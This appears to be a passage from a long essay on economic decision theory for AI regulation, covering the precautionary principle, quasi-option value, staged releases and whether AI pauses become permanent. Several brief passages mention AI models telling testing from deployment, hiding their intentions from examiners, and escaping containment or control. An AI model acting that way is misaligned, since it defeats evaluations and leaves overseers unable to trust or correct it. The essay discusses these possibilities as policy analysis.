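The weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. The strong version comes from a 1998 statement by scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists, which does not mention costs. Taken literally, the super-strong version requires complete certainty, a higher standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

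The weak versions are compatible because, as Kaivanto explains, both require governments to count the losses from wrongly blocking a technology as well as the losses from wrongly allowing it. His own model for detecting dangerous technologies includes both kinds of loss. The stronger versions conflict because each gives one value, such as safety or innovation, priority over any amount of anything else, and a government cannot give both values that priority.

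In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. Their wording is close to the weak version of the principle. If they are right, states must act, but the principle doesn't determine whether they should require safety tests or ban training runs.

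This vagueness is half of a common objection. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* reports that some critics find weak versions of the principle trivial, because nobody thinks people need certainty before they take precautions. These critics find strong versions incoherent, because precautions can also do harm, so the principle would forbid those precautions too.

The charge of incoherence is especially serious for AI. Under the super-strong principle, governments would have to stop advanced AI until scientists could show that it would not cause a catastrophe. But a worldwide system for stopping it might turn into permanent tyranny, and nobody can show that it won't, so the principle would forbid that system too. If governments then did nothing, they would be allowing the development that the principle requires them to prevent.

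Defenders could follow Gardiner and count only realistic dangers, but many people find both catastrophes realistic. They could also apply the principle only to new technologies, not to government controls on them. That would make the principle consistent, but it assumes that the dangers of control matter less. To justify that assumption, defenders would have to compare how likely and how bad the two catastrophes are, which the principle was meant to make unnecessary.

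Maximin has the same weakness. In the first table, if restraint could also end at 0, the two options would tie. If restraint could lead to permanent oppression, and that were worse than extinction (−20, for example), maximin would favour proceeding, however unlikely the oppression was.

The super-strong innovation principle also fails, but because it relies on people being able to deal with problems later. They can do that with most faulty products, but not with an irreversible loss of control.

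### Between the best case and the worst

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. In the first table, a person who gives the worst outcome a weight of 60% scores proceeding at 40 and restraint at 30. At 80%, proceeding scores 20 and restraint still scores 30. The choice changes from proceeding to restraint at 70%. The weight measures how cautious people are, not what they believe, but they could find it just as hard to agree on. The rule also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. On the ten-level scale of difficulty, a plan that fails only at level 10 can score the same as one that fails at every level except level 1.

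Another compromise is to set a minimum acceptable outcome and choose the option with the highest average among those that never fall below it. Sunstein cites experiments in which most people preferred this way of distributing goods and services to either maximin or maximizing the average. In the table, any minimum between 1 and 30 would rule out proceeding. For AI, however, there may be no option that guarantees a minimum, because both proceeding and restraint carry some risk of catastrophe.

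A third approach is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. There are several ways to choose once people have agreed on a range. They can pick the option with the best expected value at the least favourable probability in the range, which economists call maxmin expected utility. They can pick the option with the smallest expected regret at the least favourable probability. Or they can require that one option be better at every probability in the range. With the payoffs from the first table, these methods give the following results:

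| Chance that alignment is hard | Best expected value in the worst case | Smallest expected regret in the worst case | Better at every probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–60% | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
| 10–80% | Restrain | Proceed | No answer |
| 75–95% | Restrain | Restrain | Restrain |

In the middle row, proceeding has an expected value of 20 if the chance is 80%, compared with 30 for restraint. But its expected regret is never more than 24, while the expected regret of restraint could reach 63. Neither option is better at every probability, so that requirement can't be used to choose between them. If governments do nothing in that case, developers will proceed.

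Partial measures also count when we use a range of probabilities. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 10%, and a safety rule would halve it. The highest possible chance falls from 10% to 5%, which is a reason to adopt the rule, though not under strict maximin. But the range is hard to choose. Under maxmin expected utility, only the high end matters in this example, so one very pessimistic expert's estimate could determine the decision.

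### Whose beliefs a cautious planner should use

Governments could average the experts' estimates instead. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) shows that this can conflict with caution. Its opening example is a policymaker who has to regulate AI while experts disagree about whether it will improve medicine or cause extinction. In the paper's model, a planner wants to respect everyone's preferences but fears that all their beliefs may be wrong. Under the paper's assumptions, she always adopts one person's belief and ignores the rest, rather than averaging them all.

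One reason this planner doesn't average the beliefs is that she regards an average as a statistical artefact that contains less knowledge than the beliefs that went into it. Another is that the right weights would change with the policy being considered. The two medians from the forecasting tournament average 1.69%, but a planner who had to choose between them would use 3% or 0.38%, so her choice of whom to believe could decide the policy.

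The result depends on the kind of caution Mudekereza assumes, and a government could reject that caution and average anyway. In the revised version, *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, he says averaging becomes possible if people have different tastes and share some beliefs. When averaging is possible, the planner in the original paper gives more weight to people who consider a narrower range of beliefs, out of respect for their confidence. That could be a mistake with AI, where a narrow range may only show that an expert is overconfident.

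### A free hand up to a fixed limit

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), the regulator has an initial estimate of the danger but doesn't know how much a developer will learn about it during development, or how soon. Development is irreversible, and the developer keeps what it learns to itself. The developer also always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, for instance because it bears only part of the harm.

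Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that guarantees the regulator the best result however the learning goes. One such policy charges the developer a fixed fee to begin, then lets it continue without further charges up to a hard limit. Before the limit, the developer is free to respond to bad news, and if it becomes worried enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too.

The limit protects against what they call weak optimism, in which the developer is confident enough to go on but the regulator, with the same information, would stop. In one of their examples, the benefits of a safe technology grow in proportion to development, while the harm from a dangerous one grows exponentially. Suppose both think the technology is 90% likely to be safe, and the developer bears a tenth of the harm. If the harm grows at an invented rate of 10% per unit of development, the developer would stop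 after 45 units and the regulator after 22.

A tax that rises steadily with the amount of development can fail badly here. In the worst case, the developer learns nothing at first. After that, each step without a disaster makes it just confident enough to continue, and the regulator's losses can grow without limit. A good safety record therefore isn't enough reason to let a developer continue.

For AI, the limit could apply to computing power or to particular capabilities. The policy resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under supervision and within set boundaries. Kaivanto found in 2025 that the sandboxes in existing surveys did not explicitly cover general-purpose AI models. The model behind the policy also has only one developer and assumes the limit holds, so it leaves out rivals abroad and secret projects.

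Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the limit should rise or fall as the regulator learns, but only in response to the regulator's own beliefs. A regulator without the expertise to examine AI systems would have no grounds for raising the limit, even if the developer had discovered that its technology was safe.

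## The value of waiting when a choice cannot be undone

Regulators who expect to learn more can put off a decision until they have. Economists have worked out the value of waiting when one of the choices is permanent, starting with decisions about wild land.

### From wild valleys to quasi-option value

Suppose a government can flood a wild valley for a reservoir or leave it alone. If it waits, it can still flood the valley next year, but it can never restore a flooded valley. Nobody yet knows how much people will value wild land in the future. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) argued that the prospect of better information strengthens the case for putting off such a project. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect", according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible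 Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985).

The reasoning is that information helps only people who still have a choice. A government that has not flooded the valley can use what it learns about the valley's value to decide whether to do so, but it loses that option once the valley is flooded.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, use a model with two periods. Development brings a benefit B in the first period. In the second, it brings a gain G with probability p or a loss L otherwise. A government that develops now can expect B + pG − (1 − p)L. A government that waits will develop only if the news is good, so it can expect pG. Developing now is better only if

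B > (1 − p)L

This condition does not include G because the government can collect the later gain whether or not it waits. It only has to compare what it gives up in the first period by waiting with the expected loss it could avoid.

Quasi-option value is the extra value of delaying an irreversible choice that comes from being able to act on new information. Michael Hanemann defined it as the difference in expected results between two planners who both wait, one who will use the new information and one who will ignore it. It can't be negative, since a planner can always disregard what she learns.

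### A worked example

Suppose a safe launch of a powerful AI system is worth 100, a catastrophic launch is worth 0, and carrying on without the system is worth 40. The chance of catastrophe is 20%. Waiting lowers the final value by 5 and reveals whether a launch would be safe.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 | 80 |
| Wait, then launch whatever the news | 80 − 5 | 75 |
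| Wait, then launch only if it is safe | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 − 5 | 83 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 |

The quasi-option value is 83 − 75, or 8. It comes entirely from the 20% of cases in which people find out that the launch would be catastrophic and keep the 40 instead. Since 8 is more than they lose by waiting, they should wait.

The net advantage of waiting is only 3. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note to correct an economist who had mistaken the net advantage for the quasi-option value and concluded that the quasi-option value could be negative. If waiting cost 10, the quasi-option value would still be 8, but launching now would be better by 2. A second group of economists, who adapted the theory of financial options to business investment, use "option value" for the net figure, which is 3 in this example. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that their measure is the gain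 from being able to wait and learn, compared with having to choose between now and never.

Being able to wait and learn changes the break-even probability a great deal. If people have to choose between launching now and never launching, they should launch unless the chance of catastrophe is above 60%. If they can wait and learn, they should launch immediately only if the chance is below 12.5%, and give up the system for good only if it is above about 92%. Between those two values, the theory favors waiting over both an immediate launch and a permanent ban.

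Enormous benefits from AI are not enough to justify hurrying. If a safe launch were worth 1,000, launching now would yield 800 and waiting would yield 803. But when the benefits are larger, we usually also lose more by waiting. If the loss from waiting also rose tenfold, from 5 to 50, waiting would yield only 758. On the person-affecting view, most of that loss is the deaths of people who could have lived longer. Those deaths are permanent, but the survivors can still choose differently later, so the deaths count as part of the loss from waiting.

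### When the result fails

The example assumes that people will learn the truth. If their tests caught only some catastrophic systems and people launched whatever passed, waiting would be worthwhile only if the tests caught more than 62.5% of them. Some models can already tell testing from deployment, so nobody can assume that tests would catch that many. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains more generally that delay gains nothing if people cannot learn what they don't know.

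People who wait must also be able to act on what they learn. If a rival would launch the same system anyway, the 40 is no longer available, and bad news is only advance warning. Graham-Tomasi notes that learning has no effect on the first decision if it could never show that decision to be wrong.

Waiting is also less valuable when people can correct mistakes. If they could catch more than 37.5% of catastrophic launches in time to get back to 40, launching now would be better than waiting. The dispute about whether people would notice a mistake in time therefore matters a lot here. Someone who expects AI failures to be visible and repairable can accept the theory and still favour an early launch.

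### Learning from the absence of disaster

People can also adopt a technology gradually. In Graham-Tomasi's model, a planner who can develop part of the land develops less of it at first if she expects to learn more. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about AI.

In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of these sectors cannot switch back. A planner should switch a sector to the new technology when

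yearly gain > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector is stuck)

Here μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. If η is zero, the sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better.

Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so μ falls and more sectors should switch. In the numerical example in their 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster, about twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Their formulas give these results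 for two versions of the new one:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one will still come | Sectors that should have switched if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | If it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

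The better technology should therefore start to spread sooner but take longer to reach the whole economy. It should take longer because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable, and because faster growth puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of it. If the growth rate gets close to the rate at which people discount the future, adoption should almost stop.

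This result assumes that a disaster's damage would exceed the technology's benefits and grow along with them. Without that assumption, faster growth can be a reason to adopt sooner. The assumption fits loss of control or cyberattacks, since a more capable system can do more harm. It fits harms such as job losses less well, because governments could use the extra wealth to partly offset them.

Private companies in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They can also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They suggest that a government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

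The weakest part of the argument, when applied to alignment, is how the planner learns. Ten years without a disaster from weak systems are poor evidence about much stronger ones, so people should gain confidence more slowly than the table implies. Oddly, the planner also becomes steadily surer that the slower-growing technology is safe during about the first 18 years, even though no sector is using it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

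### When people learn only by using the technology

The economist Joshua Gans criticizes this simplification in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls learning that needs no adoption "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms become apparent only when people use AI. If learning works the second way, a government that holds AI back also stops finding out whether it is harmful.

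Suppose, with invented figures, that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and that if AI is harmful it also does damage of 4 in each. A government that could never learn should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below 25%. Now suppose that a period of full use would reveal the truth and the government could then withdraw AI. It should adopt AI at any chance below 40%, because even if it expects to lose in the first period, it may find out that AI is safe and benefit in the second. (The formula printed in Gans's draft would put this limit at 67%, apparently because of a wrong sign, but the payoffs in the same proof give 40%.)

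If the government cannot withdraw AI, it has a reason to start small. Assume that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI. At a 20% chance of harm, a government that could not learn would adopt AI everywhere, while one that learns from use should start with two thirds of the economy. At a 27% chance, the first government would adopt it nowhere, but the second should start with 45%. Gans summarises the effect of learning on early adoption like this:

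| | If people can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| They learn by using AI | Faster | Slower if they would otherwise adopt it, faster if they would otherwise reject it |
| They learn in the lab | No change | Slower if they would otherwise adopt it, no change if they would otherwise reject it |

Fisher and Hanemann had discussed the same problem in 1985 and accepted that the case for preservation weakens when only development can provide the information. An oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone clearing it. They thought development was rarely the only way to learn when the main uncertainty was about environmental damage, and added that the amount of development needed to learn anything also matters.

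Whether developers can discover an AI system's harms before release depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory testing can reveal a product's direct effects but may miss how people adapt to it. For example, students might lose motivation when AI makes assessment harder, or they might find new ways to learn. Developers can look for deception in a model before they release it, but they cannot observe in a laboratory how much a society will come to depend on it.

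Gans's argument also holds only if someone can act on what is learned. He is concerned mainly with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he associates catastrophic risk with future systems. If a government finds that AI is spreading misinformation, it can respond with new rules. If the first clear evidence of misalignment is that people have permanently lost control, the discovery has no value. Learning by doing is therefore a reason to use AI more widely when failures start small, but not when a failure could be immediately fatal.

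These positions are partly compatible, because a trial can provide real experience without full adoption. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either allow immediate release or require a trial, and after a trial either approve the system's release or order its withdrawal. They find that a tax on harm cannot achieve the same result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe each developer's beliefs.

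### Partly reversible releases

Companies already make some releases that are easier to undo than others. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models these decisions as a "release ladder" with two rungs. A patch, such as a small retraining or a price change, costs less and is easier to reverse than a pivot, such as a new base model.

In the model, the company privately observes how well its technology and reputation are doing. It issues a patch when their state falls to a lower limit and makes a pivot when their state rises to an upper limit. Between the limits, it is better off waiting. This produces long quiet periods, small updates and occasional major releases, a pattern Buhai thinks resembles what the leading AI companies do. The company's debts should not affect when it issues patches that are easy to undo, but they can distort the timing of pivots, which are the hardest decisions to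 reverse.

Buhai also predicts that companies publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release. If so, outsiders would learn the least when they need to decide whether to object. In Buhai's theoretical model, the company announces these silences in advance, so they don't indicate bad news, but regulators could not assume the same of a real company's silence. The predictions come from theory, and Buhai proposes ways to test them using companies' release notes and evaluation reports.

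A company that withdraws a release may not be able to reverse its effects on other people. It can withdraw a faulty update overnight, but it can't undo the break-ins people carried out with it. If it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, it can't recall the copies.

Limiting who gets access to a model keeps more choices open. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected technology partners. Anthropic wanted defenders to prepare for the model's hacking abilities before less responsible people had similar tools. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that laboratories should ask how and when to release such a model, as well as whether to release it. Attackers and defenders can use the same model, so the timing of its release determines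 how long a head start defenders get.

In the worked example, suppose a limited release reveals which case holds and loses 3 instead of 5, because some users benefit at once. If the limited release were perfectly safe, it would yield 85, compared with 83 from waiting. But if more than a quarter of catastrophic systems would cause a catastrophe even during a limited release, waiting would be better. Limited releases are therefore well suited to dangers that grow with the number of users, but much less suited to a system that could escape from a single customer's computers.

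### The same theory as an argument against early laws

Laws can also be hard to undo, so opponents of early AI laws can use the theory too. In *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold an option, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. When the gap between technology and the law widens, he thinks the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise. He points out that while they wait, governments can rely on consumer protection law, the courts and more than 500 existing federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

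Rinehart's use of the theory is legitimate if a bad law would be hard to repeal, which is an empirical question. He also admits that waiting leaves companies uncertain about future rules, and that many would prefer clear ones. His argument is strongest against a detailed law that locks in today's guesses about which systems are dangerous.

The argument for waiting is weaker against a law that provides information. If companies must report serious incidents, regulators learn things they might never discover by waiting, just as drilling provides information in Fisher and Hanemann's example of exploratory wells. Rinehart himself says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, which is a reason to pass some laws early.

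In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans finds that making companies liable for harm afterwards usually works better than banning a line of research in advance, because regulators do not yet know whether the alternative would be safer. But he also describes how a choice can become hard to reverse without anyone intending it. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, companies then developed the same design for power stations, and other designs fell behind, including one that was probably safer. Something similar could happen if developers put all their effort into AI systems that nobody can interpret. Liability would also do little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe that no courts would survive.

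### Building the capacity to act

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now but prepare to impose them quickly. They start from the possibility that AI could transform society within ten years. Nobody knows what form the dangers will take, they argue, and building a competent regulator takes years. If governments wait for clear evidence before hiring experts, they will probably be too late for a measured response.

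They therefore recommend measures that provide information or skill:

- Companies would report safety information to governments and publish what is not sensitive.
- The law would protect employees who disclose serious dangers.
- Governments would test models, hire more experts and help companies protect their models from theft.
- Regulators would be able to update definitions without a new law.

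The last of these is a response to cases like SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Only another law could have changed that limit. A few months after legislators passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on another model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

Winter and Bullock apply the same test to deregulation. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposal that would have banned states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock think Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or replace the state laws with federal ones. Supporters presented the ban as a way to avoid premature regulation, but it would therefore have been hard to reverse itself.

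The "radical" part of the proposal is that governments should spend almost unlimited money on these preparations. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the expense. The theory of option value does not support this. Hanemann later showed in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that, when the choice is all or nothing, option value can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. An expert agency is worth no more than the improvement it makes to the government's decisions, which could be very small if politicians would ignore its findings. Substantial spending may well be justified, as Jones's estimates suggest, but each measure still has to do more good than other uses of the money.

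Critics from both sides say the proposal misjudges which step is dangerous. Libertarians fear that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their measures give officials knowledge but little power over anyone, and they leave out broader emergency powers because governments could abuse them. As a result, a government might learn that a system is about to cause a catastrophe and have no legal power to stop it. Carlsmith's proposal to build brakes goes further toward providing such a power, but it also carries more of the risk of abuse that Winter and Bullock want to avoid.

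Supporters of strict rules object that companies will keep building more dangerous systems while governments prepare. Winter and Bullock reply that strict rules might not reduce the long-term risk if research continued in authoritarian countries, and that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. Their preference for light rules depends on these claims as much as on the wish to keep options open. If a launch could be catastrophic and irreversible, the original theory favours delaying it while the government learns.

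Options also need maintenance. Bullock (2026) summarised the proposal in the magazine AI Frontiers, and one reader replied that a recent Supreme Court ruling had put the Federal Trade Commission under the president's control, which would make it harder to build an expert staff there. Another reader thought the harder problem was deciding when to use the new capacity. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, which would help with that decision if the event comes early enough.

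### What each proposal makes irreversible

Almost everyone in this debate claims that their proposal keeps options open, so it helps to ask which options each one would close and what people would learn in the meantime.

| Proposal | What people might be unable to undo | What they would learn meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Launch widely now | A loss of control, or society's dependence on the system | How the system behaves in full use |
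| Release to selected users | Harm that those users do, and any stolen copies | How it behaves in limited use |
| Pause development | Deaths during the delay, and perhaps the pause itself | What research on existing systems can reveal |
| Wait before passing laws | The effects of whatever companies deploy meanwhile | What companies disclose under existing rules |
| Stop states from enforcing AI laws | Up to ten years without state rules | Nothing from experiments by the states |
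| Build state capacity | The spending, and any abuse of the new powers | What companies report and government testers find |

Every proposal risks some permanent loss, so irreversibility alone is not enough reason to reject one. People have to judge how likely the loss is, how large it would be, and whether they would learn enough to avoid it.

The case for a pause is especially sensitive to the chance that the pause becomes permanent. In the worked example, waiting is worth 3 more than launching immediately because people can still launch once they know that the system is safe. If they could never end the wait, they would be left with 35, which is 40 minus the 5 lost by waiting. A chance of just over 6% that this happens makes launching immediately the better choice.

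## Whether restrictions on frontier AI can be lifted again

The case for caution often assumes that people can end a pause but can't undo a catastrophe. In the worked example, even a small chance, q, that nobody ever lifts the pause can make launching immediately the better choice. A permanent pause is worth 35, so waiting is worth

83(1 − q) + 35q = 83 − 48q

This falls to 80, the value of launching immediately, when q is 6.25%.

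### Which permanent pauses do harm

In this example, a permanent pause does extra harm only if the system would have been safe. If a launch would have been catastrophic, people who learned this would have given up the system anyway and ended up with the same 35. The 6.25% is therefore a limit on the chance that a safe system stays banned, and the share of all pauses that become permanent can be much higher. If the 20% of systems that are dangerous stay banned forever, as they should, and 6.25% of the safe ones do too, a quarter of all pauses are permanent and waiting still breaks even.

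The limit rises quickly with the danger:

| Chance that a launch would be catastrophic | Chance of a safe system staying banned at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|
| 15% | 2% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% |

A pause that runs too long but eventually ends usually does less harm than a permanent one. If the loss from waiting (5 in the example) grows in proportion to the pause's length, a pause three times as long as planned would be worth 73, and people could accept a 30% chance of that overrun. A pause ten times as long as planned would be worth 38, almost as little as a permanent one.

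### What makes restrictions last

Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that governments would probably extend a temporary pause by default. They might agree to end it once developers prove that their next system is safe, but Barnett thinks developers could not do so in six months and doubts that they could in decades. Many people's main worry is that an AI system might hide its intentions even from those who examine it closely, so no test result would count as proof. Officials who feared an overhang, in which AI capabilities jump suddenly when a pause ends, would have another reason to keep the pause. People who fear for their jobs could also support extending it.

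Barnett puts the chance of an indefinite pause between 10% and 50%, where an indefinite pause means any legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date. This is not an estimate of q, because it counts restrictions that governments eventually lift and also includes the chance that governments impose such restrictions in the first place.

His argument is strong against PauseAI's demand for provably safe AI, and weaker against the softer conditions in Scher and colleagues' draft. But Scher and colleagues add that world leaders may also want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power, geopolitical instability and misuse before they lift the restrictions. If there were five such conditions, and each had an independent 80% chance of being met within 20 years, the chance of meeting all five would be only 33%. In late 2025, tens of thousands of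 people signed a statement calling for a ban until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe. A large enough minority of scientists could prolong such a ban by preventing consensus.

Restrictions also last because some people gain from them. An agency that licenses AI systems would lose staff and money if licensing ended, and a company that already had a licence would face new competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation to keep competitors out. During a pause on training, the company with the best model could keep selling it without fear of being overtaken. But AI companies and their investors would lose a great deal from a long pause, and they are rich and well organised. Stigler's argument therefore gives more reason to expect permanent licensing than a permanent halt.

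Officials also have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them more for harm they allow than for benefits they prevent. In 1962 President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the drug reviewer who had blocked US approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Patients who die because a good drug arrives late rarely know what would have saved them. Patients can sometimes counter this caution by organising, as people with AIDS did in the late 1980s, when they protested at the Food and Drug Administration and helped win faster approvals. People who might benefit from an AI system that nobody has built would find it harder to say what they were missing than these patients, who could name the drugs they wanted.

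### What makes restrictions collapse

Barnett also gives reasons to expect a pause to fail. Governments would all collect more tax if none offered very low rates, yet tax havens survive because each one profits from attracting foreign capital. He thinks a country that broke an AI pause could gain far more than a tax haven does. Technical progress would also make the pause harder to enforce. If a ban raised the cost of producing computer hardware by 1,000%, he estimates that ordinary progress could cancel the increase in about a decade.

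Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. This makes it less plausible that a pause would become permanent through extensions alone. Extensions could still turn a two-year pause into a 20-year one, which would be nearly as bad on the figures above. He adds that a police state could leave lasting distrust and corruption even after it ended, and compares this with eastern Germany, where political attitudes still differ from those in the west decades after reunification.

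Rivalry can end a restriction quickly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. A 1963 treaty then banned tests above ground but allowed them to continue underground. Barnett counts the 1958 moratorium among those that became permanent because of that treaty, but the lasting ban was a new agreement, made after the moratorium had collapsed.

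A pause agreed with China would face similar pressure. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Even governments that believed in a pause might abandon it. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders having to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

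### What happened to earlier moratoriums

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US government issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The pause was short partly because the scientists who had imposed it wanted to resume work and had a meeting at which to decide. They could also start with safer experiments in secure laboratories. AI developers can do something similar with weak models, but not with a system that could escape containment.

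In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research that could have made influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new process for reviewing such projects. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause on dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. Governments can therefore bring back a restriction after lifting it, which should make them less afraid to lift it. Bringing back a restriction may not work for AI, because governments could not recall a system that had already escaped control.

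The ban on supersonic flight lasted much longer. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land in the United States, because sonic booms disturbed people and sometimes broke windows. The rule limited speed instead of noise, so an aircraft that made no audible boom would still have broken it. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, which left few companies with a strong reason to fight the ban. By early 2025 Boom Supersonic had flown a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. That June, Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban and write a noise standard.

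If AI companies kept their money and influence during a pause, they would press much harder to end it than anyone pressed to lift the restrictions on supersonic flight. But a long pause could drive investors away, as wolajacy fears, and so weaken that pressure.

Nuclear power provides the best evidence for Barnett's fear. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany ordered its oldest reactors shut for three months. They never restarted, and the last German reactors closed in April 2023. But Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and the government had postponed the closures only a few months before the accident, so the pause revived a policy that was already popular.

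Companies can legally build nuclear reactors in the United States, but Barnett notes that the country's nuclear capacity has hardly changed since 1990. He attributes this partly to regulators who can keep adding requirements. Slower growth in demand, high construction costs and cheap natural gas also discouraged new reactors, so not all of the stagnation is evidence of a de facto ban.

California's ban on new nuclear plants comes closer to a standard that nobody can meet. In 1976 the state banned new plants until the federal government approved a way to permanently dispose of their most dangerous waste. The government never opened a permanent store for this waste from power stations, and the law was still in force in 2024. Companies that wanted to build plants could not meet the condition themselves. Wisconsin and Kentucky had similar laws, but their legislators repealed them in 2016 and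 2017, even though the waste problem was still unsolved. Legislators can therefore drop a condition that nobody has met, though these two states took more than 30 years to do so.

Lifting a restriction can be dangerous too. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) describes a British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. Parliament repealed it in 1896, well after such vehicles had become common. According to AEI, people had learned to expect vehicles at walking pace, so more of them were hurt when the vehicles sped up. The article gives no figures, and faster vehicles would have injured more people anyway. Vermont passed a similar law in 1894 and repealed it two years later.

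### How far to trust these cases

These examples show that restrictions can last for seven months or for half a century, but they are poor evidence of how often each happens. People who write about moratoriums choose the famous ones, and a ban that is still in force is easier to remember than one that ended quietly after a few weeks. The count also depends on when it is made, since anyone who made a list in 2024 would probably have counted the supersonic ban as permanent.

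Even a fair sample would have to be large. If two of eight randomly chosen moratoriums had proved permanent, a 95% confidence interval for the true share of permanent ones would run from 3% to 65%. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is below 6.25% would take at least 47 comparable moratoriums, all of which had ended, and nobody has that many for AI or anything much like it.

The reasons for many lasting bans still hold, so their persistence is not evidence of a mistake. Above-ground nuclear tests would still spread radioactive fallout, and most governments that ban human cloning still object to it for their original reasons. Only restrictions that outlive their justification, like the red flag law, count as harmfully permanent. The cases suggest some reasons why restrictions end or last. The short pauses ended when the people in charge wanted to resume and had agreed on rules for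 doing so, while the long ones had few powerful opponents or depended on a condition outside the developers' control.

### What has happened to restrictions on AI

So far, governments and companies have found AI restrictions easy to lift or delay. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. A president could revoke the order by signature alone, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

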